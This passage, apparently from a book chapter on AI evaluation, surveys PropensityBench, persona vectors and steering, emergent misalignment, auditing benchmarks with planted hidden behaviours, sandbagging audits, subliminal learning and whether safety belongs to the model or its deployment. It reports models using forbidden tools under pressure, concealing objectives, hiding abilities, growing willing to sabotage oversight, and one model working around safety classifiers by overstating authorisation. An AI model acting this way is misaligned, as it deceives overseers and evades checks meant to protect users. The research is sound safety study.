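One could reasonably object that these numbers reflect the design of PropensityBench more than the models. Few real employees have a safe tool that always fails, a forbidden one that always works and a board member writing to demand results. PropensityBench also sets how hard the messages push and what the tools are called, and these choices can change a score several times over, as we have seen. The average might have been 25% with gentler messages or 70% with harsher ones.

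Part of this complaint applies to every measurement of a disposition. Engineers also choose how hard to strike a glass to test its fragility. Differences between models are still informative when the scenario is the same. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash faced the same broken tools and board members, so apart from small variation between runs, the gap of 66 percentage points must come from the models. Extreme scenarios also reveal differences that rarely show in ordinary conditions, and a system used by millions of people will meet some strange situations.

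Even with this defence, the scores do not predict how often an agent will break rules at work. The 46.9% is an average over scenarios that gives equal weight to four areas of risk, and nobody has shown that deployed agents encounter such situations in similar proportions. A prediction would require knowing both how the model responds to each kind of situation and how common each kind is in a given workplace. PropensityBench provides some data on the model's responses but none on how common the situations are. The measured responses may also not carry over to deployment if the model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

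Comparisons between models can also depend on details that seem irrelevant. When the tools had alarming names, o4-mini used the forbidden tool less often than Qwen 2.5 32B (15.8% versus 22.9%). When the names were harmless, o4-mini used it more often (59.3% versus 48.5%). So which model appears safer depends on the tool names. A company choosing between them would want to know which condition its own tool names resemble, and most companies' tool names don't indicate the harm the tools could do.

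## What measurements inside the network add

PropensityBench scores changed with the names of the tools, and models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour poorly. Some researchers hope to avoid both problems by looking for tendencies in a network's activations. If a model that flatters its users has a recognisable internal state, a developer might detect that state without first finding the prompts that cause the flattery.

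### From activations to a direction

Suppose a researcher wants to measure sycophancy. She runs the model on some inputs where it flatters the user and others where it doesn't, and records the activations at one layer. Each recording is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which she can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

She then looks for something that separates the two groups of points. She might train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes an activation and predicts which group it came from. Or she might subtract the average of one group from the average of the other:

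$$v = \bar h_{\text{flattering}} - \bar h_{\text{frank}}.$$

The result, $v$, is a direction in the space. The further a new activation lies along $v$, the more it resembles the ones she recorded during flattery.

Next, she checks the result on new data. If the prompts that led to flattery were also longer or friendlier, the probe may have learned to recognise friendly prompts rather than flattery. The new data should therefore include friendly prompts that the model answered frankly.

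Finally, she changes the activations while the model is running, which researchers call *steering*. She replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and sees whether the model flatters more when $\alpha$ is positive and less when it is negative. If its behaviour doesn't change, $v$ may be a sign of flattery without being a cause of it.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, Anthropic's version of this method for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the extraction is automatic and needs only a description of the trait. The model responds to prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its absence, and the persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts. Developers can use the vector to monitor a trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning (further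 training on a smaller set of data) has accidentally introduced. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes.

Persona vectors can also remain effective through much of a model's training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from early training checkpoints of the model OLMo-3-7B and found that they still steered the finished assistant. But failing to find a vector does not show that a model lacks the trait, just as a failure in capability testing may only mean that the evaluator has not searched hard enough. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard method could not extract some directions from a model, but researchers recovered them by borrowing a vector from a related fine-tuned version.

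### Present in the network, or used by it

A probe can succeed because the network contains certain information, even if that information doesn't affect what the model does. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they knew which information affected the models' decisions. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. For example, a model might decide to break a safety policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. The other seven facts are still in the prompt, and the network may well represent them, but changing them would not change the decision.

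Zhong and colleagues showed an AI agent ten of a model's decisions and had it predict the others, sometimes with the output of a tool that measures the model's internals. They also varied the models' explanations of their own decisions. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule.

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, the best internal tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools used gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Tools that read what the activations represent gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the readings from these tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt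 and what values those facts had, not which facts affected the decision.

A gradient comes from inside the network, but it approximates the result of a behavioural experiment in which the tester changes the input slightly. The internal tools that helped were therefore the ones closest to measuring a small part of the behavioural profile.

### Bad car advice and a toxic persona

*Emergent misalignment* is the best-known case of an internal feature tracking a broad change in character. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after they fine-tuned it on code with deliberate security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly,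 GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the fine-tuning, ranked the features by how much more active they had become, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the model with each one. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, since strong enough steering can make a model say almost anything.

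The researchers worked out what each feature represented by reading the texts that activated it most. The strongest feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. They suggest that the original training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that is an easy way to fit the new data, and these characters behave badly in other ways too. *Where is the Mind?* puts this in terms of vectors. If fine-tuning adds a constant vector $b$ to the activations, and $b=\alpha v$ for some persona vector $v$ that the model already has, then the fine-tuning is equivalent to steering with $v$.

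Among the models that Wang and colleagues compared, the change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. They had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features, so some of this success was to be expected. The feature also doesn't account for all of the misalignment. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features could cause factual errors. Each set of bad data produced a different mixture of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

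Wang and colleagues also compared the toxic persona feature with a behavioural test by mixing good and bad data in different proportions. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature had already become much more active at 5% bad data, when the test score was still zero.

The test had only 44 prompts, so it may have missed some rare misbehaviour at that point. But the model may also have been as harmless as it seemed, in which case the feature was useful only as a warning of what training on more of the same data would do. Another of their models, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, is better evidence that the test can miss misbehaviour. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test while its toxic persona feature was more active than before, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more willing to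 sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues had several advantages that an auditor might lack. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it easily, and had a copy of the model from just before the fine-tuning. When they ranked the features using only the training data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. But they needed a test of misalignment to confirm that these features caused it.

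### Looking for a planted behaviour

To compare internal and behavioural tools fairly, researchers need models whose secrets the experimenters already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues arranged the first prominent contest of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from the reward model (the program that scored its answers in training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

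The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which helped some investigators find the objective, and behavioural techniques such as getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The contest involved only one model and four teams, too few to establish how much each tool contributed. It also could not be repeated with the same people, because they now knew the answer. Later benchmarks therefore use many models and AI investigators.

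Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed to have no information about the user's gender. The other secrets were a particular word and an instruction in code. The best method for getting a model to reveal its secret was to write the first few words of its reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. This succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the coded instruction, but much less often for the secret word.

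Internal tools also helped, but less. One was the *logit lens*, which treats activations from the middle of the network as if they came from the end and shows which words they would make likely. Cywiński and colleagues took the same readings from the original models, which had not learned the secrets, and these mostly didn't help, so the signal did come from the secrets. But a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, and then its activations may contain no trace of it.

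AuditBench is a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inserting false citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and in most conditions had one other tool. It succeeded if one of its ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour. The table gives its success rates with some of the tools.

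| Extra tool | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Second AI model writes varied openings for raw text to complete | 58.0 |
| Second AI model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's turn | 53.2 |
| Second AI model writes varied beginnings for the target's replies | 51.6 |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

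The first three extra tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Without the second model to write the prompts, the same techniques did no better than chatting, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. Steering the models towards honesty did harm because it often made them confess to bad behaviours they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

Other internal tools sometimes helped. One model criticised proposed AI regulations whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But it succeeded in 15 when it gave the model varied beginnings for its replies,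 which requires no internal access. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. No internal tool helped the investigator discover this, but getting the model to write the user's turns did, because it invented users who worked at Anthropic.

Some of these failures may be the investigator's fault. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions. A better investigator might have asked about programming.

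Internal evidence can also produce false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which had learned to hide their abilities in some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. Using prompts, transcripts and probes for deception, the auditors caught one of the two models that hid their abilities, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. The probes correctly flagged one model, but the odd habits also set them off.

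The auditors did a little better when Taylor and colleagues let them train the models, getting two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in the models that were hiding their ability. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a rise in performance did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. This ambiguity matters less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model is, because the training reveals the ability either way.

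### The same behaviour, easier or harder to read

These benchmarks depend on planted behaviours resembling those that arise naturally. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results for internal tools on the models with a secret word. They later realised that training on so few examples had filled those models' activations with traces of the secret, so they added ordinary conversations to the training data.

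In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this effect systematically. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed the quirk about equally often. They then tried four tools for examining the models' internals.

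The tools' success varied greatly between models that behaved alike. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had blended them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards, and usually much harder when the model had learned them from another model's answers. No training method consistently made quirks easiest to find, so there is no simple correction for existing benchmarks. A behavioural test cannot show whether a hidden behaviour in a real product has left a clear internal trace or hardly any.

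The training method can also favour behavioural tools. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviours from documents that described those behaviours. Having a model complete raw text works especially well on this half because the model can produce similar documents. In one group of these models, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 86.6% of the time. For models that learned from example conversations and were trained most strongly against confessing, no tool improved on chatting by more than about 2 percentage points.

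An auditor may also fail because a planted behaviour is weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. AuditBench's main results come from models based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so this finding does not directly explain them, but it is a reason to check that a model shows its planted behaviour before concluding that the auditing tools failed.

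Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied strange responses that models gave to ordinary users' prompts, rather than planted behaviours, and found their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

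They then asked other AI models to predict, with or without tools for examining the network's internals, whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and *natural language autoencoders*, which describe activations in English. None of them improved the predictions, even after the researchers worked hard to get the predictors to use them well. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The causal link appeared in the English descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

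Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictors steer the model or intervene in other ways, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore evidence against reading activations to explain everyday behaviour, not against internal methods in general. It is still a serious result, because all three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours.

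### A love of wolves in a list of numbers

In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They remove everything except numbers and separators from its output and fine-tune a "student" model on what remains, without the instruction about cats. They then ask the student to name its favourite animal. In many cases, it says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

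The effect depends on the two models starting from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains why. The instruction slightly shifts which numbers the teacher chooses, and the shift depends on accidental details of the teacher's weights. A student with the same details can fit those numbers by making the same internal shift, which also changes its favourite animal. In a student with different weights, the same numbers would be linked to something else, or to nothing. Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, so the signal isn't a code in which certain numbers mean "cat".

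Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. The students in these experiments learn through LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small adjustment with limited freedom. The effect was strongest at intermediate levels of freedom and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. They trained one student, a Qwen model, to imitate a wolf-loving teacher with a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The table shows how often the student then mentioned wolves when they asked about its favourite animal.

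| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention a wolf (%) |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" prompt, as in training | 97.9 |
| Empty | 13.0 |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.9 |

Calling the effect an artifact may be too strong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect became stronger when researchers trained only the student's embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into vectors, instead of the usual LoRA adjustments. The effect even appeared in Llama 3 models, which had shown little of it before.

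Subliminal learning shows that reading a model's outputs for their meaning can miss a property that the outputs carry. Nobody could tell from the lists of numbers that the teacher loved wolves. The trait still showed in the teacher's behaviour, because it would have named its favourite animal if asked, and even its number probabilities differed slightly from those of a model without the instruction. A complete behavioural profile includes both facts. It was wrong to assume that harmless-looking text has harmless effects on any model that learns from it.

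The numbers' ability to pass on a trait is also relational, like a key's ability to open a particular door. The same file can change one student model and leave another unchanged, so nobody can certify it as safe without knowing which model will be trained on it. An evaluator who tested the student in the table only with Qwen's default prompt would have found no sign of the trait either.

Internal evidence can help here, because the student's weights have changed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits by comparing the change in the student's weights with the original model's directions for particular words. This method needs neither the training data nor a guess about which question to ask. The paper also notes that earlier experiments could not always distinguish acquiring the teacher's preference from acquiring the concept. A student that keeps mentioning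 wolves may have acquired the concept without the preference, and a direction for the word "wolf" may not distinguish the two.

### Are internals the intrinsic description?

A model's weights are intrinsic to it, but many facts about its weights and activations depend on an arbitrary choice of how to write the network down. Internal measurements therefore don't always give an intrinsic description of the model, in contrast to a relational one from behavioural tests.

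Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, 3x)$ and the next layer multiplies the result by 2. For positive $x$, the output is $6x$. If an engineer changes the 3 to a 6 and the 2 to a 1, the output stays the same for every $x$. But when $x$ is 1, the unit's activation is 3 in the first version and 6 in the second. If a unit counts as "on" when its activation exceeds 4, this unit is on only in the second version for that input, even though the two networks always behave identically.

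The order of the units is arbitrary too, as long as each unit keeps its connections. A layer of 1,000 units has about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ possible orders, all with the same behaviour. If unit 512 responds to sarcasm in one network, we can't infer anything about unit 512 in another unless someone has first matched up the units.

Researchers can compare networks without matching units by measuring how similar each network's activations are for different inputs. For example, a layer of two units might have activations $(1, 0)$ for "cat", $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "dog" and $(0, 1)$ for "car". A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. By this measure, "dog" has a similarity of 0.8 to "cat" and 0.6 to "car". Swapping the two units doesn't change these similarities.

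This is a relational description of the inside of a network, since it describes each activation by its relations to the others. It depends on which inputs the researcher includes, and on some arbitrary choices, such as the scale of each unit. If an engineer makes the first unit's activations ten times larger and adjusts the next layer to compensate, the network behaves the same, but the similarity of "dog" to "cat" rises to 0.997 and the similarity of "dog" to "car" falls to 0.07.

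The results of interventions are more robust. Suppose somebody reorders or rescales the units of a layer, changing every activation from $h$ to $Dh$, and adjusts the next layer to cancel this out. The persona vector is a difference between average activations, so it changes from $v$ to $Dv$. Steering the new network then gives

$$Dh + \alpha Dv = D(h + \alpha v),$$

which has the same effect on the output as steering the old one. "Adding the sycophancy vector makes this model flatter more" is therefore true of both versions or of neither, as long as the researcher states the strength as a multiple of $v$. But this statement describes what the model would do under certain conditions. It is a disposition, with an unusual kind of context that reaches inside the network.

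The two networks that drew the same skull responded differently when researchers changed their weights. Reordering or rescaling units would not explain that, so such differences are intrinsic to the networks and not just matters of notation, even though they don't show in the pictures.

The names researchers give to internal features bring in another outside standard. Wang and colleagues called a feature the "toxic persona" because of the texts that activated it and the behaviour it caused. A persona vector likewise starts from a human description of a trait. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses the common practice of checking whether such a name predicts when the feature will be active. A name can pass this check even if it only describes something that tends to accompany what the feature does, and it may then fail when the data change.

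Descriptions in ordinary English have the same weakness. A natural language autoencoder has one model that turns an activation into a description and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions contain demonstrably false claims about the input, and that more training does not make these rarer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce the false claims. They also found that performance on all their auditing tasks improves at first, but that long training can make the descriptions worse for some of them.

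### Can evaluators do without it?

Because a tester can measure a disposition by varying the context and observing the behaviour, Voudouris and colleagues argue that such measurement is logically independent of explaining a network's mechanism. A theorem by Zhong and colleagues helps to show how far this goes. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new input $X$. An observer already has a record $D$ of the model's past answers and any explanation $V$ that the model has given. If an internal tool adds the reading $W$, the best possible accuracy in predicting $Y$ improves by an amount that satisfies

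$$0 \le \text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ is the information the reading provides about the answer beyond what the observer already had. If $D$ were a complete behavioural profile, it would give the probability of every answer to every input, so $I$ would be zero and no internal tool could improve the prediction. Voudouris and colleagues are therefore right in principle, at least about a model whose weights stay fixed.

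Real records are tiny, so $I$ can be well above zero, and an internal reading may help an evaluator decide what to test next, as the sparse autoencoder did with the model that opposed AI regulation. Voudouris and colleagues' method needs this kind of help because it starts with a hypothesis about which features of the context matter but offers no procedure for finding one. So far, though, the evidence favours simpler ways of finding hypotheses. In AuditBench, having a second model write many varied prompts worked better than any internal tool.

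Internal evidence is harder to replace when the question is about the mechanism itself. For example, only a trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation showed that the model had misdescribed how it added 36 and 59. Internal evidence may also matter more if a model can recognise a test, because evaluators then have trouble creating the context they care about.

When an internal reading and a behavioural test disagree, a developer should not automatically trust one over the other. The toxic persona feature was a good reason to run further tests on the model that had learned to cheat, but the alarms about Taylor and colleagues' harmless models were false. A developer could not have told these cases apart before running the further tests.

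## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its deployment

Developers measure a model's capabilities and tendencies, and look inside its network, largely to decide whether it is safe to release. But the harm a model does depends on more than its own properties. It also depends on who uses the model, what they want and what other resources they have, and a developer can find out only some of this in advance. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers cannot prevent misuse by changing the model alone.

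### An email with an attachment

Suppose somebody asks a model to write an email telling a colleague about an urgent deadline and asking her to open the attachment. The same email is harmless if the attachment is a project plan and phishing if it is malicious software. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a criminal doesn't need to show the model the attachment, so the model can't tell which kind of email it is writing. A developer could make it refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails at all.

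Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in other kinds of misuse. Somebody trying to build a biological weapon would mostly ask the same general questions about synthetic biology as legitimate researchers. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Neither the weapon builder nor the propagandist needs a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, so training the model to resist jailbreaks would not stop them.

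Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised, which are a problem however they are used. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew this example when a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented. They still think developers can reasonably block all nude images, but not all emails.

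A rough calculation shows why these cases differ. Among requests that look the same to the model, let $h$ be the share from people with harmful aims. Let $H$ be the harm done by granting one of those requests, and $B$ the benefit of granting a legitimate one. Refusing them all does more good than harm if

$$hH > (1-h)B.$$

If one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, refusing all email requests makes sense only if a phishing email does more than 9,999 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. Sexual images of children have no benefit, so refusing to generate them is right however much or little harm each one does. Nude images have some legitimate uses, but many developers judge the benefit small enough to give up.

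The calculation changes if the system has more information about the user. Wybitul (2025) discusses a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, a question that could be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it. Wybitul proposes training a model to handle virology in a separate part. When a question activates that part, the system checks whether the user has permission to ask about virology, and stops the model if not. The value of $h$ should be much lower among approved users, so the system can answer them and refuse everyone else. This works only where somebody can check credentials, and it would be hard to decide who should be allowed to use a model for a task as common as writing emails.

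### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend placing most defences where attackers use a model's outputs. Email scanners can examine a link or attachment that the model never processed, and links can be checked against lists of malicious web addresses. Companies that host models can also look for misuse afterwards, which is easier than judging each request alone because a single account may have made hundreds of requests that can be examined together.

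They also want developers to assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. In earlier work with a larger group in 2024, they judged that open models, whose weights anyone can download, added little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities but a substantial risk of intimate images made without consent. The low estimate for cybersecurity may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

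Their other recommendations concern *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They think it should give early warning of what attackers can now do, since people can always misuse a model. They also want outside groups to lead it, because a developer that finds its model useful for hacking, and can't prevent this, must admit to knowingly releasing a hacking tool, and so would be better off not finding out.

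Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or the deployment. He thinks choosing between them takes careful judgement, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

This claim is weaker than his title suggests. Better tyres prevent road accidents, but a tyre does not have an accident rate of its own. Changing a model can likewise reduce harm even if the amount of harm depends on its users. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, since they say that aligning models is useful and that models should refuse certain requests. O'Keefe's objection is much stronger against the sweeping title of their essay than against its argument.

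The remaining disagreement is about how much safety should depend on the model itself. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes a wider debate about regulating models, in which supporters say that acting during training and release can reduce the risks of all later uses, while critics say that it is ineffective and holds back innovation and science. Both points follow from the fact that one change to a model affects every product built on it. This makes it efficient to prevent harm by removing something almost nobody needs, but removing something many people need takes it away from all of them.

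### When the model has the facts

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies "less strongly" to problems such as accidents and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), but do not analyse these in detail. It is weaker there because it depends on the model lacking information, and a model that behaves badly by itself may have all the information it needs. In PropensityBench, agents under pressure often used a tool despite having information that it was forbidden and harmful, and no malicious user had hidden anything from them. A developer can reasonably try to fix this behaviour by changing the weights.

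Deployment still affects how much damage a bad tendency can do. An agent that would delete records under pressure cannot do so without access to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a threat from misaligned AI that arises only if both the deployment and the system's capabilities meet certain conditions. People must rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system must be able to pursue goals on its own and hide what it is doing.

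Controls around such a model must constrain the model as well as its users. Anthropic reports that when its staff used Mythos 5.1, the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The cases show that a safeguard's strength depends partly on the model's tendencies.

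Even in cases of misuse, some of the problem lies in the model. A model that cannot verify who is asking still has to respond to what the user claims. Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model. Accepting such claims too readily is a tendency of the model, even though their truth depends on the user, and developers can train models to accept them less readily.

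### Valves, robots and electric motors

Engineers dealt with a similar question before language models existed. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson argues that safety is an *emergent* property, which arises from how a system's parts interact. On her view, it makes no sense to call a valve safe without knowing what plant it is in. The valve may be reliable, in that it always opens when it should, but a plant can have an accident even when every part works as its designers specified.

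Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and machines keep the system within safe limits. A post about losing control of AI, also titled *Engineering a Safer World*, lists what a controller needs: ways to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. A model asked to write a phishing email can decide and act, since it can refuse, but unlike an email scanner, it cannot sense the email's attachment.

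McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the engineers' approach *downstream* safety because it assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. They give the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home, it may have close contact with frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can use. In the factory, maintenance workers are likely to be most at risk, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

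*Upstream* safety means assessing a general model before anybody knows all its uses. It relies on testing what the model can do, for example whether it could acquire resources to run more copies of itself. McDermid and colleagues say that a downstream engineer would not count this ability as a hazard, because a model might use the extra copies to draw cats or to look for signs of cancer. Downstream engineers may also aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, whereas tens of percent of jailbreak attempts can succeed in upstream tests. McDermid and colleagues say that whether this success rate is acceptable also depends on the context.

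But downstream methods are difficult to apply to a general model. Car engineers sometimes assess a part separately, as a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues discuss an electric motor that manufacturers might fit to every wheel, only to the rear wheels, or in some other arrangement. An engineer who does not know which car the motor is for has to consider all of these, which is harder than analysing one real design. A language model can be combined with tools, prompts and users in practically endless ways, so developers have good reason to start with capabilities.

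McDermid and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. Upstream testers would identify general ways a model goes wrong, and downstream engineers would work out what each means in a particular product. For example, models often do worse when conditions differ from their training. An engineer working on a self-driving car trained in France would ask whether German road signs have different sizes or meanings, and whether misreading them could cause a crash. The suggestion is sensible, but McDermid and colleagues present it as a subject for research, not a working method.

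### Can a model be safe everywhere?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. McDermid and colleagues discuss four kinds of argument that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 and that an AI safety case might use. A developer might argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, that existing controls would prevent one, that the model could cause one but reliably behaves as intended, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it to be safe.

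The argument from inability comes closest to treating safety as a property of the model. Let $R(\theta, E)$ be the expected harm from a model with weights $\theta$ in deployment $E$, which includes its users, tools and safeguards, and let $r$ be the most harm we are willing to accept. The model is safe in one deployment if $R(\theta,E) \le r$. It is safe in general if

$$\max_{E} R(\theta,E) \le r,$$

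where the maximum is over all realistic deployments. This still mentions deployments, but nobody has to know which one the model will be in. A tiny model that can barely form a sentence meets this condition for catastrophic harm, so its developer can call it safe in this respect without further details. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples do not refute this, because they involve models that are already useful to criminals.

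The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, and evaluators can test only some deployments. McDermid and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a strong case for inability without understanding the model's internals. An argument from controls avoids this problem but applies only where the controls are in place. McDermid and colleagues are most sceptical about using one AI to judge whether another is safe, since two models trained on the same data may miss the same problems.

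### How the European Union sorts the risks

European rules address both the model and the conditions in which it is used. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce *systemic risk* from the most advanced general-purpose models. A model currently qualifies if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples. Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but under it companies should also consider, as far as they can foresee, the software that will include a model and the computing power available to it.

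The chapter, also online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has an appendix that lists possible sources of systemic risk. The appendix uses the term *affordances* for what a model's configuration and surroundings make possible, such as access to tools.

| Source of risk | Number of entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Cyberattacks; persuasion; knowing that somebody is evaluating it |
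| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent; a tendency to "hallucinate"; colluding with other AI models |
| Affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools; level of human oversight; number of users; vulnerability of the surroundings |

Some entries are on odd lists. "Lack of performance reliability" is listed as a propensity, although a model may be unreliable because it finds a task too hard. How easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails is listed with the number of users, although two copies of the same weights would be equally easy to retrain. These choices matter little when a company is only looking for risks, since the lists are not meant to be complete.

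The difference between capabilities and other sources matters more when companies set thresholds. For each of the main risks, the chapter requires them to define at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Tiers must be based on capabilities but may also include propensities, risk estimates or other measures. The number of users can therefore help define a tier, but not on its own. When companies decide whether the overall risk is acceptable, they have to consider much more, including the chance that their tests missed some of the model's abilities or that somebody will get round the safeguards.

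In the chapter, "model" usually means every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions and the same versions with few or no safeguards. A company therefore cannot meet its obligations by testing only a version with filters. When the chapter compares two models, however, "model" means a single version. What counts as the model thus depends on the question the regulator is asking, whereas for Harding and Sharadin it would depend on what evaluators hold fixed.

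### A threshold and then a decision

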